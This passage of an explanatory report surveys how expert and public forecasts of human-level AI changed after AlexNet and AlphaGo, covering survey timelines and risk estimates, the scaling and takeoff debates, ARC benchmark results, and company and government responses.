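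A survey's forecast can depend heavily on who responds. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Surveying more of one group could therefore shift the date by years even if no one changed their mind. The 2016 team compared respondents with people who hadn't replied and found only small differences in seniority, citations and origin, but the two groups could still have differed in opinion.

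The response rate has halved since then, but *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. This may bias the results in the other direction.

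### Every task or every job

The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than eight years of progress did. In 2016, most respondents estimated when machines could do every task (the HLMI question), and they gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years. A smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of that within 122 years.

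Logically the two events should be close together, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap has narrowed since 2022 but never closed:

| Even chance of machines doing | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

Grace and her co-authors say they don't know the reason. The HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, people answering the occupations question first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs probably brings obstacles to mind that the word "task" does not.

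A second effect came from the form of each question. As with the milestones, people gave earlier dates when they named a year for a given probability than when they named a probability for a given year. In 2023, answers to the first form gave an even chance of HLMI within 17 years, and answers to the second gave 34. The published date combines answers to both forms.

In the survey's third approach, which didn't mention a date, researchers estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area has covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% should take another 15 at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far from the 93 for all occupations. That gives the HLMI dates some support, although progress in separate areas wouldn't necessarily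 produce one machine that can do everything.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against quoting a single median year. Its analysis of the 2023 answers pools tasks and occupations and gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range summarizes what the surveyed researchers believed better than the single year 2047 does, though 2047 is much easier to quote.

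### Did the results of the 2010s shorten forecasts?

No survey can properly test whether AlexNet convinced experts that human-level AI was closer than they had thought, as is often said of both AlexNet and AlphaGo. Müller and Bostrom were running their poll around the time of AlexNet's victory, and the next large survey used a different definition of human-level AI and a different sample.

The 2016 survey took place two months after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, so it can't serve as a "before" measurement for AlphaGo either. But the researchers surveyed had noticed the change in their field. Two-thirds said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said the first half. The median career was six years long, so the second half began in about 2013 for a typical respondent.

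The evidence is better for the results between 2016 and 2019, and it goes against the claim that they brought forecasts forward. Zhang's team surveyed researchers in the autumn of 2019, after OpenAI Five had beaten OG and AlphaStar had beaten two professionals. The combined forecast for human-level AI was 2060, compared with 2058 when the 2016 answers were analysed the same way, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 2019 survey used an easier definition of human-level AI, which should have produced an earlier date, so its panel may even have been slightly more cautious than the 2016 one.

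The team also wrote to everyone who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 people's answers to the same question in both years. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this shift could easily be chance, and it doesn't prove that experts had lost confidence. But because the same people answered the same question, the comparison avoids the usual doubts about samples and definitions, and it shows no sign that they had come to expect human-level AI sooner.

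The researchers did become more optimistic about some specific tasks. In 2016 the forecast date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was 2059, and by 2019 it had moved up to 2034. Zhang's team suggests new language models may have been the reason. Expecting faster progress on novels is consistent with thinking that a machine able to do everything is 40 years away.

By 2022 the forecast date for HLMI had become one year earlier, and the date for all occupations had become 28 years later. The best argument that progress in machine learning affected these forecasts starts from researchers' habit, seen in the milestone forecasts, of giving the same number of years whenever they are asked. If they had still said "45 years" in 2022, the HLMI date would have been 2067. They said about 38, so perhaps the results of the intervening years kept the date from moving later. But that is a much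 weaker claim than that forecasts had shortened.

### The jump between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey closed before ChatGPT came out, and the next one ran in October 2023, after GPT-4. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. AI Impacts tested both shifts among respondents who named years for given probabilities and found them statistically significant.

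The sample had also expanded from two publication venues to six, but this is unlikely to explain the change in forecasts, because respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Of the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average shift was only one year.

The timing suggests that language models caused the change, but the survey didn't ask people why they had changed their minds. Two widely publicised open letters in 2023 had also warned about the dangers of AI, and governments had begun to discuss regulation. Researchers could have been responding to the systems, to the public argument about them, or to each other. In the 2024 survey, the forecast date was another five years earlier, though the answers were 21 months old by the time the survey was published.

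### What researchers hoped and feared

Most of the surveys also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The table gives the median for each outcome except the neutral one. The 2023 column comes from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Outcome | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
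|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 25% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% |

Between 2016 and 2023, the typical researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome halved, while the estimate for an extremely bad outcome was the same in both years. News reports on these surveys usually focus on the extinction figure and leave out the drop in optimism.

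Müller and Bostrom had found more fear in 2012–13. Their respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an extremely bad outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. That average isn't comparable with the medians in the table, because a very worried minority raises an average more than a median. The differences between groups are more informative. Attendees at AGI conferences gave an average of 24%, and the most-cited authors gave 8%.

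Respondents also disagreed widely, which a median does not show. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and another 25% gave it no chance. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so respondents did not split into separate camps of optimists and pessimists.

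In a separate question, respondents estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but a small shift in answers can move the median a lot because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% said 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if a few in every hundred had chosen 5% instead. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the general finding by noting that four differently worded questions in 2023 all produced medians of 5% or 10%.

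Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looks instead at the range of answers in the 2024 survey, where a quarter were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That fairly describes the probabilities, but respondents agreed more on what to study. In 2016, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and in 2024, 72% wanted more AI safety research. They split almost evenly on the speed of development, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

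Other risks worried respondents more often than extinction did. Portfolio reports that 83% saw AI making false information easier to spread as cause for substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. It also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question.

### The public mood

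Newspapers offer a longer record than any poll. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined *New York Times* coverage from 1986 to mid-2016 in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They paid online workers to read paragraphs that mentioned AI, rate each as optimistic or pessimistic, and mark specific hopes and fears, so they could track fear of losing control of AI separately from the general tone.

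In a study of one newspaper's articles, coverage of AI grew sharply after 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout the period studied, by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that raised fears of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in the last years of the study as in the 1980s. Hopes for AI in health care and education also grew. The period includes AlexNet and AlphaGo's match with Lee, but neither can have started the rise in coverage, which began three years before AlexNet. One newspaper's articles are only a rough guide to what the public thinks.

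American public opinion shifted at about the same time as researchers' forecast dates for human-level AI. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. In another Pew survey from 2025, cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

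The public is still both hopeful and fearful about AI. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control. In the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53% can't be compared with the researchers' percentages because "somewhat likely" can cover almost any probability.

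### Where forecasts stand in 2026

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Intelligence explosion" | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI | 2050 |

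These dates differ by more than 20 years, partly because they are for different events. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's latest update, whose title places this period "in 2027 After All".

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, defines AGI by a list of tests. Its weaker standard includes passing a kind of Turing test and exploring Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that DeepMind's first Atari-playing program failed at. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is far higher: AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Its median forecasts are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

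In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). A narrower question was when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037.

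One question gave the panel several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest match. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected, according to an exchange on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. The expected share of the panel can differ widely from the probability. A forecaster who is sure that progress will be slow, but expects a fifth of the panel to choose the fastest scenario, would answer 20%.

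Some researchers believe that human-level AI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a looser definition of AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI existed and another 24% expected it within two years. 52% said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% said that current methods were enough. The poll was small, and its respondents may not be typical.

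## What did optimists, people worried about risk, and sceptics conclude?

Optimists concluded that general learning methods and more computing power would keep producing better AI. People worried about its dangers concluded that a huge jump in ability could come with little warning, while sceptics thought the winning programs were far narrower than they looked. Each group made some predictions specific enough to check in 2026. The optimists' prediction about computing power has held up best, although the rapid growth in computing power that made it famous soon slowed. Whether ability could jump suddenly is still an open question. The sceptics were right about what the programs of the 2010s lacked, but often too pessimistic about their successors.

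### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argues that general methods exploiting computation beat methods built on human knowledge. He reasons that computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so building in expert knowledge looks like the best way to make progress. Over a longer period, however, computation becomes far cheaper, and programs that can use more of it perform better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers like to see their own understanding at work in a program.

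DeepMind's Go programs fit this pattern, since each successor to AlphaGo used less human knowledge and played at least as well. But AlphaStar fits it badly because it depended heavily on human replays.

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were still supplying knowledge, but now through the design of the networks and their training data. A person decided that AlexNet should apply the same filter across the whole picture, and other people collected and labeled the photographs it learned from. Brooks also objected to the cost of the computation and pointed out that chips were improving more slowly than before.

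A 2020 experiment tested part of this dispute. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, an image network without AlexNet's sliding filters. Trained on ImageNet alone, it was less accurate than comparable ResNets, but after training on about 300 million pictures it outperformed them. The assumption built into the filters had helped only while data were scarce, as Sutton would expect. Brooks still has a point, because people designed the transformer and gathered the pictures. Language models also depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, learned from text.

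### A 300,000-fold increase

In 2018 OpenAI estimated how much computation had gone into well-known AI systems. Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations a second for one day. For AlexNet, it multiplied the number of graphics cards by their speed, the days of training and the share of the cards' capacity in use:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 = about 0.006 petaflop/s-days

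Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computing, roughly 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, which amounts to 18 doublings in five years. OpenAI estimated that the doubling time had been 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about two years between 1959 and 2012. The individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that is small compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

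Most of the increase in computing came from paying to run more chips at once, and better chips explain only part of it. Important ideas could still need little computing. Training the model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long developers could afford the growth in compute. The compute used by the largest projects was growing tenfold every year, but its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, that cost would reach $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in about four years. Even with government money and much better chips, the trend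 in compute could last ten years at most. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that he expected it to continue for another five years.

Brockman was wrong, and the trend ended well before Carey's limit. At the growth rate OpenAI had reported, the largest training run would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced that month, took about 3,640, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

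Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, some of whom founded the research group Epoch AI, re-estimated the trend in 2022 from 123 systems. They found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier. In 2024 Epoch estimated that compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year, or doubling every five to six months. That is much slower than OpenAI's figure but far faster than before 2010.

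Carey also calculated when the largest training run would use as much computation as simulating a human brain for 18 years. His middle estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the original trend would have reached by about the start of 2022. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used close to 6 million. The milestone is weak evidence about intelligence, though, because estimates of the computation needed to simulate a brain vary so widely that AlphaGo Zero had already passed the lowest one.

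### Was the rise good news or bad news?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in December 2018 that OpenAI's finding was a reason to expect slower progress. If the advances since AlexNet had needed 300,000 times as much computation, the methods had improved less than people thought. Progress would then slow when companies could no longer increase their spending so quickly.

The finding also supports the opposite conclusion, because it identifies something companies can buy to get better results. Suppose a system's ability is roughly its computation multiplied by the quality of its methods. If you learn that the computation was larger than you thought, you can either lower your opinion of the methods or raise your opinion of the system's ability. The choice depends on how well anyone can measure ability.

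The optimists have the better record so far, because larger training runs kept producing more capable systems after 2018. But Garfinkel's warning about what happens when spending stops growing hasn't been tested yet, because spending is still growing.

### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against waiting for a clear sign that human-level AI is near. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without looking foolish.

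Yudkowsky argues that AI progress will produce many warning signs but none that people agree is an alarm, because they can explain away any result short of human-level AI. After a program does something impressive, they can always say the task was easier than it looked. They will often be right, because the first impressive tasks a program masters tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. He thought this was true of Deep Blue and chess. AlphaGo worried him more because its methods were fairly general.

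He also doubted that experts would see human-level AI coming, because they judge its distance by how hard their work feels with current tools, and the tools keep improving. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that it was far off, he asked for the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a program must work out what "it" refers to.

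The panelist's two-year forecast about the Winograd schemas was correct, but only narrowly, and it gave almost no warning of the progress that came a few months later. The two years ended around the end of 2018. In February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71%, and that July Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90%.

Researchers still disagree about how near human-level AI is, so the prediction that no sign would settle the question has held up too. ChatGPT came closest to settling it. Yudkowsky's case against forecasting is weaker, since a few people did predict AlphaGo by extending a trend. He would answer that nobody knew in advance which forecasters to believe.

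### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design. Go programs had also gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.

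Part of this is overstated. Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year for decades, and Brundage had shown how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware. Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen the result either, and says he lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. His first reading of the Lee match, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), was that superhuman play might look like an even game that the machine happens to win. He then added a note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had partly invalidated the post.

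Hanson had already explained why he wasn't persuaded in *How Different AGI Software*. A small team can greatly improve one product, as DeepMind did with Go. But human-level AI would have to do nearly everything an economy needs, so he compared it to a whole nation, which advances through many small improvements by many firms. He expected no team to get very far ahead of the others, and asked for a dataset of software projects that would show whether AI was an exception. After AlphaGo Zero, he added that it was another simple, widely useful tool, like methods for sorting lists, and that broad ability would require complicated combinations of such tools.

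Language models have partly contradicted both Hanson and Yudkowsky. One fairly simple design, trained on a great deal of text, can write, translate and program, a far wider range than Hanson expected from a single tool. Daniel Kokotajlo made this point about GPT-2 and GPT-3 in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post. Yet no company has overtaken the rest of the world, and several sell models of similar ability, as Hanson expected. Yudkowsky has since written that simple systems generalised even better than he had thought. He now finds it more plausible that AI could spend some time at roughly human level before going further.

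### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that AI might transform the world but expected the change to be visible in advance. He argued in 2018 that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and that such a version of a very powerful AI would already have enormous effects. As a test, according to AI Impacts, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled in a single year.

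When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as a counterexample to smooth progress, because it broke the trend in Go ability with little new technology. He argued that similar machinery doesn't guarantee similar results, since chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but haven't built a space programme. Christiano expects smooth progress mainly in crowded fields where people are already investing heavily. Computer Go wasn't such a field before DeepMind, so AlphaGo is a poor test of his view.

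World output was still growing at about 3% a year in the mid-2020s. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until an AI can kill everyone, so this doesn't favour either man's view.

They did find one disagreement they could settle sooner. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano conceded after systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, though Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the olympiad had certified only Google's result.

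By their own scoring, the gold medal earned Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, since he had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the systems solved five problems no harder than ones AI could already solve, and failed on the sixth. Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025, and none did.

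### Learning like people

Sceptics looked at how much practice the programs had needed to win. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, first released in 2016, Brenden Lake and colleagues compared DeepMind's Atari player with a person learning Frostbite, a game about building an igloo from floating ice. The program practised for about 924 hours of game time and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester who had practised for about two hours.

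Lake's team thought people learn faster because they already know something about objects, causes and other people's goals. People can also switch goals immediately. Someone who has learned Frostbite can try to lose as quickly as possible, or to finish just ahead of a friend, while the Atari program would have to be retrained with a new reward.

The gap in practice time soon narrowed. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues reported that EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, had beaten the median human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked whether a three- to tenfold jump in learning speed would count against gradual progress. EfficientZero still learned one game and one goal at a time. Today's language models can follow a new instruction immediately, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read.

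### Marcus and the knowledge built into AlphaGo

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten weaknesses of deep learning in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that neural networks needed too much data, transferred poorly to new tasks, did not distinguish correlation from cause, and were hard to trust. He suggested that deep learning might be nearing its limits and would need to be combined with other methods, including ones that manipulate symbols and rules.

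The same month, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus objected to the claim that DeepMind's programs had started from nothing. Their designers had supplied the tree search, the rules and a network suited to a grid. He was right, and he concluded that researchers should ask which knowledge to build in. MuZero later dropped the rules from its search, and DeepSeek's reasoning models learned without tree search, so neither the rules nor tree search is always necessary.

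The wall Marcus warned of hasn't appeared, as recent results in mathematics show. His prediction that networks would need help from other methods is harder to judge. AlphaProof relies on a proof checker, and many chatbots run ordinary programs to do calculations, which is close to the mixture he recommended. But the networks at the centre of these systems also improved greatly on their own. His complaint that networks can't be trusted has held up best, and KataGo's defeats are a good example of the problem.

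### Performance and competence

Brooks made a related point in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). When people see a machine perform a task well, they wrongly credit it with the competence a human would need to do the same. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume that this person knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that nobody eats one. A program may produce the same caption without any of this knowledge. People had made the same mistake about the classifiers that failed on chairs lying on their sides.

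On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year. He predicted that the "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work that somebody had already published. In his January 2024 scorecard, he counted language models as that next big thing. He got the timing right, but language models are a form of deep learning, so counting them as something beyond it is generous. He also predicted that robots with dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030, which is still undecided.

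Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to foresee. It also adds five predictions for the years to 2036, about quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, neural computation and language models. On self-driving cars, he says that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether the technology succeeds in the United States, and that the figure to watch is how often people have to intervene. Later in 2026, Brooks retired his old prediction tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* because few dates were left to check and many technologies had gone in directions that nobody expected.

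### Chollet's test of new problems

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave the sceptics their clearest test. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence if a developer can buy that skill with unlimited practice. OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, his formula has this form:

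intelligence = difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If two programs reach the same skill from the same starting knowledge, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet also created a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, so memorising old answers doesn't help much.

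Larger language models made slow progress on ARC. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, but the test puzzles were new to it. Chollet had been right that bigger networks alone would struggle, and he accepted that o3 could adapt to new problems.

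The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has made them harder twice. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses more complex grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) uses small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the controls. People can solve all of its games.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the first contest | About 20% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 75.7% |
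| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Both Astra scores come from the same day, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what the model can see of its earlier moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so its score of 62.7% is the one to compare with other systems. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing a long history. The 37-point difference therefore shows how much a system's score can depend on the software around the model, rather than a gain over time.

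Which score is fairer depends on what those features do. If they help with any long task, using them is like giving a person a notebook. If OpenAI tuned them to games like these, they contain some of the designers' knowledge, which Chollet's definition is meant to discount.

OpenAI says that Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. When o3 appeared, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The first ARC test remained difficult for AI for about five years, and the third for less than six months on the more favourable harness.

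## How did companies, governments and researchers respond?

Companies responded first. Less than two months after ImageNet's organisers released the 2012 results, four companies were bidding for the three people who had built AlexNet. Governments responded to the Lee Sedol match. South Korea announced an AI fund two days after the last game, and China published a national plan 16 months later, though both had AI projects before the match. In research, neural networks became the standard method within a few years, and the largest projects moved from universities to companies.

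### $44 million for three people

The Chinese search company Baidu made Hinton the first offer, $12 million. Hinton wondered whether others would pay more. On a lawyer's advice, he, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, which had no product and no other employees, and then auctioned it. The journalist Cade Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, places the sale in Room 731 of Harrah's, a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, in December 2012. A leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, was meeting there that week.

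Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind emailed their bids, as Metz recounts in his book *Genius Makers*. DeepMind, then two years old, soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction while Baidu was still bidding and chose Google, because he cared more about where the three would work than about getting a higher price. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which draws on the book, puts the final price at $44 million.

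The AlexNet paper was public and anyone could copy the method, so Google was mostly paying for the people. Besides money, it could offer them the chance to run much larger models. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's".

### DeepMind, OpenAI and the professors

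In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun to head a new research laboratory. Google bought DeepMind the next month, a few weeks after the Atari preprint appeared. Reported prices ranged from $400 million to $650 million. The machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun (2014) wrote that companies had already invested heavily in the field, but not at this price. DeepMind had little revenue, and Google funded its research for years. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

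OpenAI was partly a reaction to that purchase. In a May 2015 email later released in a lawsuit, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build human-level AI anyway, it would be better if Google weren't first. That December, they and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with Sutskever as research director and $1 billion in pledges. Donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft because donations would not cover the computing it wanted.

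Total spending is harder to measure because each count covers something different. *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in *The Economist*, says that technology companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. The figure comes from Quid, a data firm. Another firm, CB Insights, counted about 140 purchases of AI companies by large technology firms between 2011 and mid-2016.

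Companies hired many AI professors from universities. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 in the United States and Canada who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, 68 of whom kept a part-time post at their university. Pay was a major reason for the moves. DeepMind's staff costs in 2016 were about $345,000 per employee. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI companies and raised less money for them.

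### South Korea's fund

On 17 March 2016 South Korean President Park Geun-hye promised one trillion won (about US$860 million) for AI by 2020. According to Gizmodo, she said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

A programme of that size takes more than two days to design. Part of the money was for a research centre, to which companies such as Samsung and LG also contributed, and according to Gizmodo the centre was reportedly already in the works. The match seems to have determined the timing and publicity of the announcement, and perhaps the amount of money. South Korea did not become a leader in AI as a result. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes analysts who thought the country was well behind China and the United States and would struggle to keep up.

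### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

The best-known account of China's response is *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing. He compares AlphaGo's victories to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik, which frightened the United States into a space programme. He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol and that the country "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. Less than two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

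Kai-Fu Lee's account is more careful than its title phrase, because he concedes that the excitement didn't quite match America's reaction to Sputnik. He also had a financial interest in the boom as an investor in Chinese AI companies. The phrase predates his book. Two professors who had advised the government on its plan used it when they spoke to the *New York Times* in July 2017, and several outlets repeated it, including Axios in *China declares AI war with US* (2017). It later reached American policy writing, where the Belfer Center (2020), a Harvard research institute, stated it as fact and recommended Lee's book. The many later mentions therefore add little evidence beyond what Lee and the two professors said.

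The dates allow a better test:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten provinces issue 11 AI plans |
| January 2016 | DeepMind reveals AlphaGo |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Central agencies issue a three-year plan for AI and the internet |
| July 2016 | China names 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them for AI |
| September 2016 | Experts meet to plan "AI 2.0" |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the 16th megaproject |
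| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The cabinet publishes the national AI plan |

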